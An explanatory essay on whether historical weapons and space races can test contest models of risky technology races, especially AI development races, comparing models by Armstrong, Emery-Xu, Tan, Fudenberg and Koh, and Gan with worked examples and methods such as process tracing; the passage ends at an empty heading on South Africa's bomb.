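# Can history test models of risky technology races?

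## What do models of risky technology races say, and what would test them?

A contest model is a mathematical model in which rivals spend effort, or give up safety, to raise their chance of winning a prize. Economists have used these models for decades to study firms racing for a patent. Since 2013 a few researchers have applied them to technologies whose hasty development could bring a shared catastrophe, a disaster that one competitor causes and all of them suffer. They focus mainly on advanced artificial intelligence, but the same mathematics applies to biological weapons and any other invention that rewards whoever finishes first and harms everyone if the winner was careless.

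These researchers often use history to illustrate the models. The atomic bomb is a natural choice because, as Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, few cases of developing a transformative technology have been studied so much. They also use the missile race of the 1950s and the secret weapons programmes of the Soviet Union and South Africa. An illustration shows only that somebody could fit the model to a case. A test requires a case that could have counted against the model, and what would count against it depends on what the model claims.

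### The basic race

Several later models extend the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is the speed it could reach with no precautions, and chooses a safety effort between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety effort slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the technology works as intended equals the winner's safety effort. If it doesn't work as intended, a catastrophe destroys the value of the race for everyone.

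A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. Enmity is how much worse it finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At enmity 0, a team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1, it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret the values in between as percentages, so at enmity 0.4, losing to a rival is 40% as bad as a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a catastrophe to a rival's safe victory.

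To predict what the teams will do, the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. The reasoning is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that all teams take the same care and one considers taking slightly less. This would raise its chance of winning, which it prefers to losing, but a victory it would have had anyway would become more likely to end in catastrophe. The gain and the loss balance when each team's safety effort equals μ/(η·n), where μ is the highest capability a team could have, η is enmity and n is the number of teams (if the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety). With two teams, enmity 1 and μ = 1, each chooses 0.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 50%. With five teams the risk is 80%, even though no team wants a catastrophe or misjudges its probability.

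The three authors were surprised to find that more information can increase the risk. If the two teams in this example learn their own capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, because a team that finds itself weak now has a reason to gamble. In the version of the paper published in *AI and Society* in 2016, they write that the practical lessons hold if the results persist in more realistic models.

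### Two states and an uncertain finish

One unrealistic feature is that the best score always wins. Research involves luck, and a weaker laboratory sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore let performance change the odds without settling the result. Their competitors are two states, i and j, each of them a unitary actor, that is, a state treated as one decision-maker with one set of aims and beliefs. State i's performance is

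k_i = x_i − s_i

where x_i is its research capability, which its wealth and military spending fix before the race begins, and s_i is its safety effort, again between 0 and 1. The chance that state i wins follows a logistic rule:

Pr(i wins) = exp(m·k_i) / [exp(m·k_i) + exp(m·k_j)]

Here exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss whatever the two states do. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at m = 5 and a 99% chance at m = 50. Each state then chooses its safety effort to make its expected payoff as large as possible:

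s_i·Pr(i wins) + (1 − η)·s_j·Pr(j wins)

The first term is the value of winning, 1, times the chance that state i wins and then implements the technology safely. The second term is the value of a rival's safe victory, 1 − η, times the chance that the rival wins and then implements it safely. A catastrophe adds nothing because its value is 0.

The algebra is easy when both states know both capabilities, in the limit where m grows without bound and the better performer always wins. The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead of the follower. The leader's safety effort is the smaller of 1 and Δ/η, and the follower's is (1 − η) times the leader's. In this limit, Emery-Xu and colleagues recover the result of Armstrong and colleagues.

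Each unit of safety effort lowers performance by one unit, so a leader with a gap of 0.3 could make a safety effort of 0.3, where 1 is complete safety, and still draw level with a follower that took no precautions. If the enmity is 0.6, the formulas give a safety effort of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for the leader and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for the follower. The leader wins with a very slightly higher performance, and the risk is 1 − 0.5, or 50%.

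The leader chooses a safety effort of 0.5 because the follower would overtake if the leader took any more care. If the leader chose 0.6, for example, the follower could win with a safety effort just under 0.3. Winning would then be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, while staying behind would be worth 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. When the leader chooses 0.5, the follower can win only by dropping below 0.2, so winning is worth less than staying behind, which is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

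| Case | Gap Δ | Enmity η | Leader's safety effort | Follower's safety effort | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Half the gap | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 75% |
| Half the enmity | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0% |

Halving the gap makes it easier for the follower to overtake, and the leader sheds precautions to stay in front. Halving enmity removes the danger, because the follower then minds losing too little to gamble, even against a leader who takes every precaution. The leader's choice depends only on the ratio of gap to enmity, so a gap of 0.15 with an enmity of 0.3 also gives a risk of 50%. A historian who found a reckless leader therefore could not tell from the recklessness alone whether a narrow lead or a bitter rivalry caused it.

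Away from the limit there is no general formula for the equilibrium, so it has to be computed numerically. For the starting point in the table, the risk is about 25% at m = 5 and about 51% at m = 10, close to the 50% of the limiting case. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a similar pattern in their own simulations with public capabilities: risk rises steeply with decisiveness, then falls slightly once m passes about 20. In their main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above roughly 6. In less decisive races public knowledge is safer, because weak competitors learn that they are far behind and stop taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues also compare these results with four historical races.

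### A number, a direction and a reason

The claim that the risk is 50% is a numerical prediction. To check it, a historian would need to measure the gap and the enmity on the model's own scale, where the unit is the performance given up for complete safety. No weapons programme recorded either in that unit. The historian would also need outcomes from many similar races, since one race that ends safely is compatible with a risk of either 5% or 50%. Some modellers still try to produce numbers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the hurdle to racing into three parts, which are discounting of the future, the harm that falls on others and the contest itself, and computes the size of each for a calibrated period of AI takeoff. Calibration gives a model's parameters plausible values but does not check whether its answer is right.

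A comparative static predicts only the direction in which behaviour changes when one condition changes. In the two-state model with public capabilities, a wider capability gap never lowers safety effort in the limiting case. More enmity never raises safety effort, whatever the states know about each other. When states do not know their rival's capability, higher decisiveness raises the risk of disaster unless that risk is zero. If the loser's experiments can also cause the disaster, both states take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

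Predictions about the direction of a change are much easier to check than predictions about its size. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2006), in *Monotone Comparative Statics for Models of Politics*, show that for a wide class of models, ordinal data and simple statistical tests are enough to check directional predictions. For a race, this means knowing whether the gap was wider in one year than in another, and whether precautions grew or shrank between them, without having to establish the gap's exact size.

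Such predictions hold only if everything else stays the same. In a set of slides called *The empiricists are coming, the empiricists are coming!*, Bueno de Mesquita (2016) says that the theorist derives "carefully qualified all-else-equal predictions" and the empirical researcher has to persuade sceptics that no other difference explains the result. This is hard to do for a weapons race because, as a project nears completion, its scientists grow more certain, its spies report more and the war around it may turn. The most promising design is a within-case comparison of the same actor before and after one condition changed, preferably over a period too short for other conditions to change. Researchers could in principle also use such comparisons to choose between rival models. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision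 to deploy, while Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

But a model can correctly predict how behaviour changes and still be wrong about the cause. A contest model might predict that a state will relax its efforts when its enemy falls behind, but the state might do so because its treasury wanted the money back. This is why mechanisms matter. A mechanism is the chain of steps by which a condition produces the behaviour. In the worked example, one of those steps is the leader's fear that the follower will overtake. Evidence for this mechanism would be documents showing that officials knew of a precaution, understood that it would delay them, and rejected it because of the rival. If they rejected it to save money, or because nobody senior took the danger seriously, the mechanism was not at work, even if the timing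 fits the model.

Political scientists call this kind of inquiry process tracing. In *Qualitative Investigation of Theoretical Models*, Lorentzen, Fravel and Paine (2016) argue that it is as useful as statistics for judging a formal model, because a formal model is an account of who knew what and chose what in which order. They give an example from outside the arms-race literature. In a well-known model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, unequal countries lose their democracies because the rich want to escape redistribution. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined seven collapses of democracy in highly unequal countries and found signs of that motive in only two. Even if inequality and collapse had been strongly correlated, that would not have rescued the explanation. Process tracing has a practical advantage for studying technology races because one well-documented case can provide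 evidence about a mechanism, whereas testing a comparative static requires at least two situations.

Some political scientists doubt that any of this tests a model. Clarke and Primo (2007), in *Modernizing Political Science*, compare models with maps, which are neither true nor false. An underground map distorts geography but is still a good guide to the trains. They point out that false assumptions can yield true predictions, so a successful prediction does not show that a model is right. A failed prediction shows only that some assumption is false, which researchers already knew. This argument is hard to answer if the question is whether a model is true. But Clarke and Primo still want researchers to ask whether a model is similar enough to a real system for a particular purpose. Lorentzen and colleagues, who agree that all models are strictly speaking false, ask nearly the same thing when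 they judge whether a model is a useful guide to a particular setting. The purpose of race models is often to give advice. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for example, draw conclusions from theirs about when governments should disclose their capabilities. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether the forces in the model were strong enough in real races to support such advice.

Lorentzen and colleagues accept an objection to a model's assumptions, such as that no government is a unitary actor, only if the critic can offer another assumption that fits the case better and significantly changes the model's conclusions. The logistic rule meets that standard because it is closer to how research works than a rule by which the best score always wins, and it reverses the ranking of public and private knowledge in races of low decisiveness.

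### What a historian would have to measure

Six quantities matter, and they differ greatly in how well archives preserve them.

| Quantity | What the historian needs to know | Usual state of the records |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | How far ahead the leader was, and how far ahead each side thought it was | Fairly good: test dates, production figures, intelligence estimates |
| Enmity | How much worse a rival's safe victory seemed than one's own | Indirect: speeches, alliances, war plans |
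| Decisiveness | How strongly a small lead raised the chance of winning | Almost none; technical forecasts give hints |
| Safety effort | What a competitor gave up in speed or performance for safety | Partial: reviews and delays leave papers, precautions that nobody proposed leave none |
| Information | What each side knew about the other's capability | Often good, but late, since the files are secret |
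| Perceived risk | How likely decision-makers thought a catastrophe was | Scattered: calculations, minutes, memoirs |

Even the gap between competitors is hard to measure. Lorentzen and colleagues discuss a study of the Korean War by Branislav Slantchev, who measured the balance of power by counting troops in and near Korea. China's share was almost 70% in September 1950 and as low as 57% in October, which implies that a clear Chinese threat would have deterred the United States in September but not in October. The answer for October changes if China's whole standing army is counted against all American forces in Asia, and the answer for September changes if the count allows for the Chinese troops' poor equipment. A technology race can be measured in at least as many ways (first successful test, weapons in service, scientists employed), and the leader on one measure may not lead on another.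 Lorentzen and colleagues recommend measuring the same thing in several ways and defending the choice of measure if the results differ.

Enmity (η) is harder to measure because it combines hostility with the size of the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that η is low between bitter enemies who are both designing a slightly better tank, because they have little to lose by coming second. Historians therefore cannot infer η from diplomatic relations alone. Bova and colleagues show that effective enmity also falls when competing firms promise to give away part of the winnings, even if the firms remain just as hostile.

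Emery-Xu and colleagues propose measuring decisiveness indirectly, by how certain people say they are about a technology. They assume that people who express certainty also believe that extra effort will reliably bring victory nearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the critical mass of uranium-235, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, ran from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for accurate forecasts of when a bomb would be ready. The measure is ingenious but loose, because scientists who become sure that a weapon will work have more reason to spend on it even if no rival exists. Certainty and haste could therefore rise together for reasons unrelated to decisiveness.

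The model uses one number, s, for both the effort a state puts into safety and the probability that nothing goes wrong, and it assumes every state knows how effort translates into that probability. Real officials had to guess, so they could take extensive precautions against a danger that did not exist or ignore one that did. Historians therefore have to measure safety effort and perceived risk separately. To learn what officials believed, they have to use what Lorentzen and colleagues call transcript evidence, meaning what the people involved said or wrote. This evidence can be informative. Hein Goemans and Mark Fey used speeches, reports and armistice negotiations to argue that Germany's leaders resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 because they would have lost their posts after a modest peace. But such statements can also be self-serving. An official who skipped a precaution has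 good reason to recall later that the danger was negligible, and one who wanted a larger budget had good reason to overstate how close the rival was.

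## Where do the models disagree, so that evidence could choose between them?

In most contest models, rivalry makes competitors less careful than they would be alone, so historical evidence of a reckless race gives little reason to prefer one model over another. The models differ on what happens when one condition changes. Greater danger restrains competitors in some models but not in others, and the effects of better information, a wider capability gap and an additional rival also vary. In most of these cases, much of the difference comes from a single assumption, often about something historians can look up, such as what a government expected its rival to do next.

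### Does a greater danger restrain the competitors?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan considers two states that are both able to deploy a dangerous technology. Deployment costs I. With probability π the technology is safe, and the state that deployed first (the leader) wins a prize worth V while the follower gets almost nothing. With probability 1 − π there is a catastrophe, which costs each state D. If the follower's share of the prize is zero, the expected payoffs are

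Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead if the first expression is larger. The term (1 − π)D appears in both expressions and cancels, so the condition becomes πV > I. The size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision, because a state faces the same chance of the same loss whether it deploys or lets its rival deploy.

Suppose that π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 100. Each state prefers leading to following if the prize is worth more than 12.5. But with the risk of catastrophe included, the leader expects a net gain only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. With a prize of 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower expects to lose 20, so both states try to deploy first. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the upper threshold rises to 262.5 and the lower one doesn't change. A larger catastrophe therefore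 widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss.

The probability of a catastrophe does matter in this model. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the lower threshold doubles to 25, because the leader is less likely to survive to enjoy the prize. Officials should therefore hesitate if they come to think a catastrophe is more likely, but not if they only come to think it would be worse.

The cancellation also requires both states to be equally careful. If a state believes that its own version would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, it has an extra reason to deploy first, worth 0.1 × D. When D is 100, this equals the whole cost of deployment. A larger catastrophe would therefore speed up the race in this case, but it would slow a state that thought its rival was more careful.

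Tan's result depends on what a state gets by waiting. He takes the rival's acceleration as given, so if a state waits, the rival simply deploys instead. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike first keeps the peace and gets 0. In that case, a state strikes first only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is positive, where π is now the chance that a first strike succeeds. With the same numbers, the threshold is 37.5 instead of 12.5, and it rises with D.

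Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the research organisation RAND, model the choice two players face before a race begins. As Tan describes the model, the players choose whether to cooperate on safe development. If the advantage of moving first exceeds the harm from a catastrophe, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. If the harm exceeds the advantage, they are in a coordination game, where each does best by matching the other's choice. The prospect of a large enough catastrophe can therefore keep the players from starting a race, but it does not guarantee that they will cooperate.

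Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* does not take the rival's behaviour as given either. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. A catastrophe can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. Restraint here means developing no faster than g once capability has caught up with safety research.

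Two comparisons give the result. They are easiest to follow if the hazard, the rate at which catastrophes arrive, is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and with safety research. If both race, each firm's profits grow at the rate α − β. If both hold to speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth but brings a hazard of λ. When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms do better if both race. Restraint then cannot last, because either firm can race on its own and get at least the payoff it would get if both raced.

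If a firm has a small lead and expects its rival to race whatever happens, it gives up (1 − g)α in growth by slowing to g. This is more than in the previous case because the rival's progress continues to hurt it. The firm slows down only if λ is above (1 − g)α. When λ is between the two cut-offs, each firm does what it expects the other to do, whether that is slowing down or racing.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the discount rate is 3, so the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. They set the hazard at the equivalent of a constant 0.9 and give one firm a lead of 0.1. If the leader races at once, it earns 0.345 for each unit of its current profit flow. If it slows down and the rival catches up and keeps racing, it earns 0.340. If the rival catches up and then also holds back, the same formulas give 0.370. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects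 the rival to do after catching up.

Above the upper cut-off, always racing is no longer an equilibrium for firms. But firms that have already gone far beyond what safety research can cover may still race forever, because they would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up. So a race observed under high danger counts against the model only if the competitors started from a fairly safe position.

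The two models disagree about what happens when one side holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys and nobody is any safer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the more advanced firm creates the danger, so a leader that slows down reduces it at once, and the rival may slow down in return. Officials who considered a pause will often have discussed what the enemy would do. If they assumed that the enemy would finish regardless, their situation resembled Tan's model. If they thought a pause would buy time, or that the other side would match it, the danger does not cancel out of their decision as it does in his model.

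Historians would also have to establish which aspect of the danger had changed, because Tan varies the size of the loss while Fudenberg and Koh vary its probability. For example, a report that an accident would destroy a country rather than a city is evidence about D, and a new calculation of the chance of an accident is evidence about π or λ.

The effect of a higher hazard also depends on whether the danger ends when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that it does, that stopping is irreversible, and that each firm sees at once when the other stops. The firms then stop no later than the point where the hazard overtakes the proportional gain in profit from continuing. In one of their examples, doubling the initial hazard cuts the longest possible race from about 3.5 units of time to 1.7. But if the risk persists after development stops, a uniformly higher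 hazard lengthens the race, because firms already facing a severe risk have less of a future to protect. A stockpile that could go off by accident is closer to this second case, while the first better describes a single dangerous test.

### Does it help to know more about a rival?

Armstrong and colleagues find that more information about capabilities can increase the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly agree, proving that competitors who do not know their own capability are always at least as safe as competitors who know only their own. But whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on decisiveness. In their main simulation, the more dangerous of the two switches when decisiveness is near 6.

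The reason is that the danger comes from different races in the two cases. When capabilities are public, it comes from races between near equals, in which the leader drops precautions to stay in front. When they are private, it comes mostly from competitors who know they are weak and gamble. As luck becomes more important, near equals gain less from dropping precautions, and both soon become more careful. Weak competitors who cannot see their rival's capabilities adjust more slowly. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the best score always wins, so it cannot show how the order changes with decisiveness.

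This explanation also predicts that a competitor should become less careful when it learns that a rival is close, and more careful when it learns that the rival is far away. That is easier to check than decisiveness, which is very hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the prediction with a grid of four cases. They classify the space race (a small gap, publicly known) and the race for intercontinental missiles (a large gap, privately known) as high risk, and South Africa's nuclear programme (small and private) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (large and public) as low risk. The cases match the predictions, but there is only one in each cell and they differ in many other ways, so the grid is closer to an illustration than a test.

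In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint can depend on whether a firm sees its rival's progress in time to respond. Suppose each firm sees the other's capability only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly abandons restraint can then build a lasting lead before the other reacts. With the numbers used above and a constant hazard of 0.9, restraint survives only if the delay is shorter than about 0.6 units of time. If the hazard is below the lower cut-off, no amount of openness produces restraint, and if it is above the upper one, restraint survives any delay. Openness therefore reduces the danger at intermediate hazards and makes no difference at others.

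*Racing to Ruin* instead models news that the rival has stopped, which arrives after a random delay. If each firm is certain that the other is rational, fast enough news rules out endless racing. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other may be a type that never stops. Rational firms can still stop on the same date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also means that a firm loses less by continuing to race on the common date and stopping only after seeing proof that its rival has stopped.

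In the paper's worked example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. If the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is an endless race. If news arrives faster still, stopping is an equilibrium again. Better monitoring can therefore make matters worse at first, by ruling out stopping, until the average delay falls below about 0.6 units.

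Publishing discoveries has a different effect because it gives rivals the capability itself. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan shows that competitors who publish every finding immediately slow to the pace they would have chosen together. No one can get ahead, and each bears all the extra danger its own research creates.

Historians therefore have to ask what a government learned about its rival, as well as how much. If a government discovered that its enemy was a year behind, that case is relevant to the result of Emery-Xu and colleagues. The negotiating record of an arms agreement is more relevant to *Racing to Ruin*, especially if it shows whether better inspection made governments more willing to stop or more inclined to wait for proof.

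### Does a wider lead make a race safer?

In the basic race, a wider capability gap makes the leader more careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe that the Centre for the Governance of AI summarises on its website, the gap's effect depends on how hostile the laggard is. The model concerns states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A highly hostile laggard that is fairly close behind cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the result, a larger gap increases risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low.

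In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the follower can cause the catastrophe. In the basic race of Armstrong and colleagues, the follower takes less care than the leader but never wins, so its carelessness harms no one. A record of who cut corners on safety would separate the two models. The basic race describes a case better if leaders cut corners to stay in front, while *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes it better if the worst risks came from states that knew they were behind.

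When the laggard is harmless, a longer lead can make the leader race, the opposite of its effect in the basic race. In the earlier example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, with a constant hazard of 0.9 and a leader level with safety research, the formulas imply that the leader holds back if its lead is below about 0.29 and races if its lead is longer, even when the rival would hold back after catching up. Holding back means giving up the whole lead, so a leader that is further ahead has more to lose, and it must also wait longer for the rival to catch up and hold back too. This leader races to keep its advantage, whereas the leader in the basic race sheds precautions because it fears being overtaken. Historians could check whether leaders with a secure lead used it for reviews and safer designs or tried to extend it.

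The models also disagree about what happens when somebody makes the technology safer. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, safety improvements may achieve less than expected, or even backfire, through risk compensation (people take more risks once each one seems smaller). Gan finds that this offsets only part of the benefit. In his scenario, making safety research 25% more productive lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 66%. It would fall to 63% if the competitors did not speed up in response.

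In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress makes restraint possible in more situations, but restrained firms keep pace with safety research, so they develop faster too. To choose between these models, a historian who found that development sped up after a safety advance would also need to know whether competitors had gone further than the new safeguards could cover.

### Do more rivals make each one less careful?

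Armstrong and colleagues find that additional teams increase the risk. Gan reaches a similar result by a different route. In his model AI laboratories choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research, and a laboratory delays for another month only if this reduces the hazard by enough. The required reduction is the laboratory's hurdle:

Hurdle = N·r + κ·(N − 1)·p

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving earlier improves the odds of winning, and p is the share of the industry's final value that the winner receives as a prize. An additional laboratory raises the first term because each laboratory then bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. It also raises the second term because there is one more rival to beat, although p falls. In Gan's scenario, the hurdle is 5.0% a month with two laboratories, 8.3% with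 three and 10.6% with four. The share of computing power used for capability research rises from 11% to 50% to 95%, the model's maximum.

This calculation keeps the total hazard fixed for a given level of research, however many laboratories share it. If each new laboratory instead adds a full hazard of its own, the hurdle is highest with three laboratories and falls to about 7.5% a month with five, so each laboratory may race less hard as the field grows. In Gan's calibrated cases, the total risk still increases because something can go wrong in more places.

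A historical test would need a race that a new competitor joined, with records of an existing competitor's precautions before and after the entry. If the existing competitor became more careful, that would be hard to reconcile with the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, but it could fit Gan's model if the newcomer had brought a danger of its own. Total risk is a poor measure because nobody can observe it directly, and in Gan's cases it rises under both assumptions.

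### When either outcome fits

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing and restraint are both equilibria when the hazard lies between the model's two cut-offs. Fudenberg and Koh do not offer a rule for which will occur, so the model would fit whether a historian showed that two rivals in that range raced or held back. The same is true of *Racing to Ruin* when trust is at an intermediate level.

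Lasting restraint at a low hazard would count against such a model, as would endless racing from a safe starting point at a high hazard. But to know which case applied, a historian would need values for λ, α, β and g, which no archive contains. The inconclusive range, where either outcome fits the model, has width (1 − g)β, so it grows with the damage that a rival's progress does. In the example above, raising β from 1 to 1.9 moves the lower cut-off from 0.5 to 0.05, and either outcome would then fit at almost any hazard up to 1. This makes weapons races hard to use as a test, because one side's gain in them is often close to being the other side's loss.

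The competitors' expectations of each other test the models better than the outcome does. In the racing equilibrium, each side believes that if it slowed down, the other would keep racing. In the restraint equilibrium, each believes that the other will hold back too, and one way to sustain this is a threat to race after any breach. Suppose that the hazard was in the inconclusive range and that officials with a small lead raced even though they were confident the enemy would match a pause. That would count against the model, although the race alone would not. Evidence that two rivals moved from racing to restraint without any change in the danger or the prize, for example after a negotiation that altered only what each expected of the other, would also help choose between the models, because *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for such a shift and Tan's model does not.

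Tan's model is therefore easier to refute. It makes only one prediction for each set of conditions, and if the prize is large enough, it predicts that somebody deploys. A case in which two rivals could have deployed but both held back for years would be strong evidence against it. A defender of the model could reply that the prize was too small or that the technology wasn't ready, so the historian would have to rule out both explanations.

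### Calibrated scenarios are not evidence

Numbers can make a model look better tested than it is. Gan reports that AI takeoff would take 18 months with three laboratories racing, and 69 months under a shared rule on research. Takeoff here runs from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Gan takes the race's 18-month length and the 75% probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that the laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses κ so that racing laboratories in the model spend that share. The model was therefore bound to produce an 18-month race. He says the numbers describe a scenario and do not estimate any laboratory's capabilities or the actual risk.

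The 69 months are an output, but they depend on the same inputs and on what the common rule can do. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the result is 30 months. No one has observed a takeoff of either length. The calculation shows what follows if the assumptions hold. That is useful for comparing policies, but it isn't evidence that the assumptions are true.

Researchers could test part of the model by estimating κ from other data. The fitted value implies that a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. Records of earlier commercial races might show whether a head start had a similar effect. If those records gave a value for κ, researchers could no longer choose one that reproduces the assumed speed, so the model's prediction about speed could turn out to be wrong.

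The table lists the main disagreements and the observations that would help to settle them.

| Change in conditions | What the models predict | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe would do more damage | Tan: no deterrent effect once the race is under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon: restraint becomes possible before it starts | Whether rivals who could both deploy held back after learning that the damage would be greater, and what each expected the other to do |
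| A catastrophe becomes more likely | *Cooperating against Catastrophe*: racing gives way to either outcome, then to restraint. *Racing to Ruin*: a shorter race, or a longer one if the risk outlasts development | Whether new estimates of the danger shortened programmes whose risk would end with them, and lengthened programmes whose risk would persist |
| Rivals learn each other's capabilities | Armstrong and colleagues: more risk when enmity is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues: more risk only in decisive races | One competitor's precautions before and after a disclosure, in a race where luck mattered a great deal |
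| Rivals learn sooner what the other is doing | *Cooperating against Catastrophe*: restraint is easier at intermediate hazards. *Racing to Ruin*: stopping can become harder before it becomes easier | Whether better inspection made governments readier to stop or more inclined to wait for proof |
| The capability gap widens | Armstrong and colleagues: a more careful leader. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*: at intermediate hazards, a leader more inclined to race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*: depends on the laggard's hostility and capability | What a secure leader did with its lead, and whether the leader or the laggard cut corners |
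| The technology becomes safer | *Cooperating against Catastrophe*: restraint is easier. Gan: competitors speed up and lose part of the benefit. *Safety Not Guaranteed*: they may lose all of it | Whether competitors went further than the new safeguards could cover |
| Another rival enters | Armstrong and colleagues: less care by each. Gan: the same, unless the newcomer adds a hazard of its own | An existing competitor's precautions before and after the entry |

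## How much can a handful of cases support?

Emery-Xu and colleagues use a four-case grid to rate the risk that each laggard took, and every rating agrees with their model. They call this part of the article "Empirical Illustrations", and none of their proofs depends on it. But they write that their analysis can explain how laggard states behaved, and they suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous missile race by credibly sharing its capabilities. A government that took this advice would be treating the cases as evidence.

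An episode can be evidence for a contest model only if there was a contest and one competitor's carelessness could have brought disaster on the others. Researchers also have to code the gap without looking at the outcome, and measure risk by safety effort instead of by how fast or how much a state built.

| Case and its place in the grid | Was there a race? | Could careless development have caused a shared catastrophe? | Basis for coding the gap | Basis for rating the risk |
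|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's bomb (private, small gap, low risk) | No | Unlikely: an accident would mainly have hurt South Africa | Unclear | Secrecy put ahead of speed |
| Race for intercontinental missiles (private, large gap, high risk) | Yes | Mainly through war | What American officials believed | Number of missiles built |
| Space race (public, small gap, high risk) | Yes | No | Launch dates four months apart | Speed and political priority |
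| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (public, large gap, low risk) | No, most members never entered one | Not from programmes that nobody started | Known stockpiles | Absence of a weapons programme |

The missile race was certainly a race, but its high rating is based on a count of missiles. The United States tested its first intercontinental missile in 1958, had 40 by 1961 and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues model races for a new technology, which they distinguish from competitions to build more of an existing weapon. A missile count belongs to the second kind. It shows how much a government bought, so a careful programme with a large budget would get the same rating as a careless one. The United States also added most of these missiles after 1961, by which time it had learned that its estimates of the Soviet force were wrong.

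In the space race, "small" and "public" are reasonable codings, since the first American satellite followed Sputnik by only four months. A shared catastrophe is harder to find. Emery-Xu and colleagues say in a footnote that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races, and they cite the loss of the shuttle Challenger as evidence that it still carried some risk. That accident killed an American crew in 1986 but did not harm the Soviet Union. The high rating seems to reflect speed, since Eisenhower gave new priority to the delayed Vanguard satellite project after Sputnik.

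Sputnik could still support a good within-case comparison. It suddenly changed what Americans knew about their rival, so historians could check whether Vanguard's engineers dropped tests or reviews in the weeks that followed. A Vanguard launch failed that December, which may be a sign of haste, but early rockets often failed anyway.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an agreement among many states, most of which never tried to build a bomb. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, countries such as Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability but stayed out of the race because everyone knew how far behind they were. Members also received civilian nuclear technology and risked strong retaliation if they broke the rules, and either of these could explain their restraint even if there was no race. North Korea was also known to be far behind, but it started a weapons programme, which Emery-Xu and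 colleagues attribute to high enmity. Their model allows for this, but unless somebody measures enmity before looking at the outcome, it can be used to explain away any exception.

### South Africa's bomb

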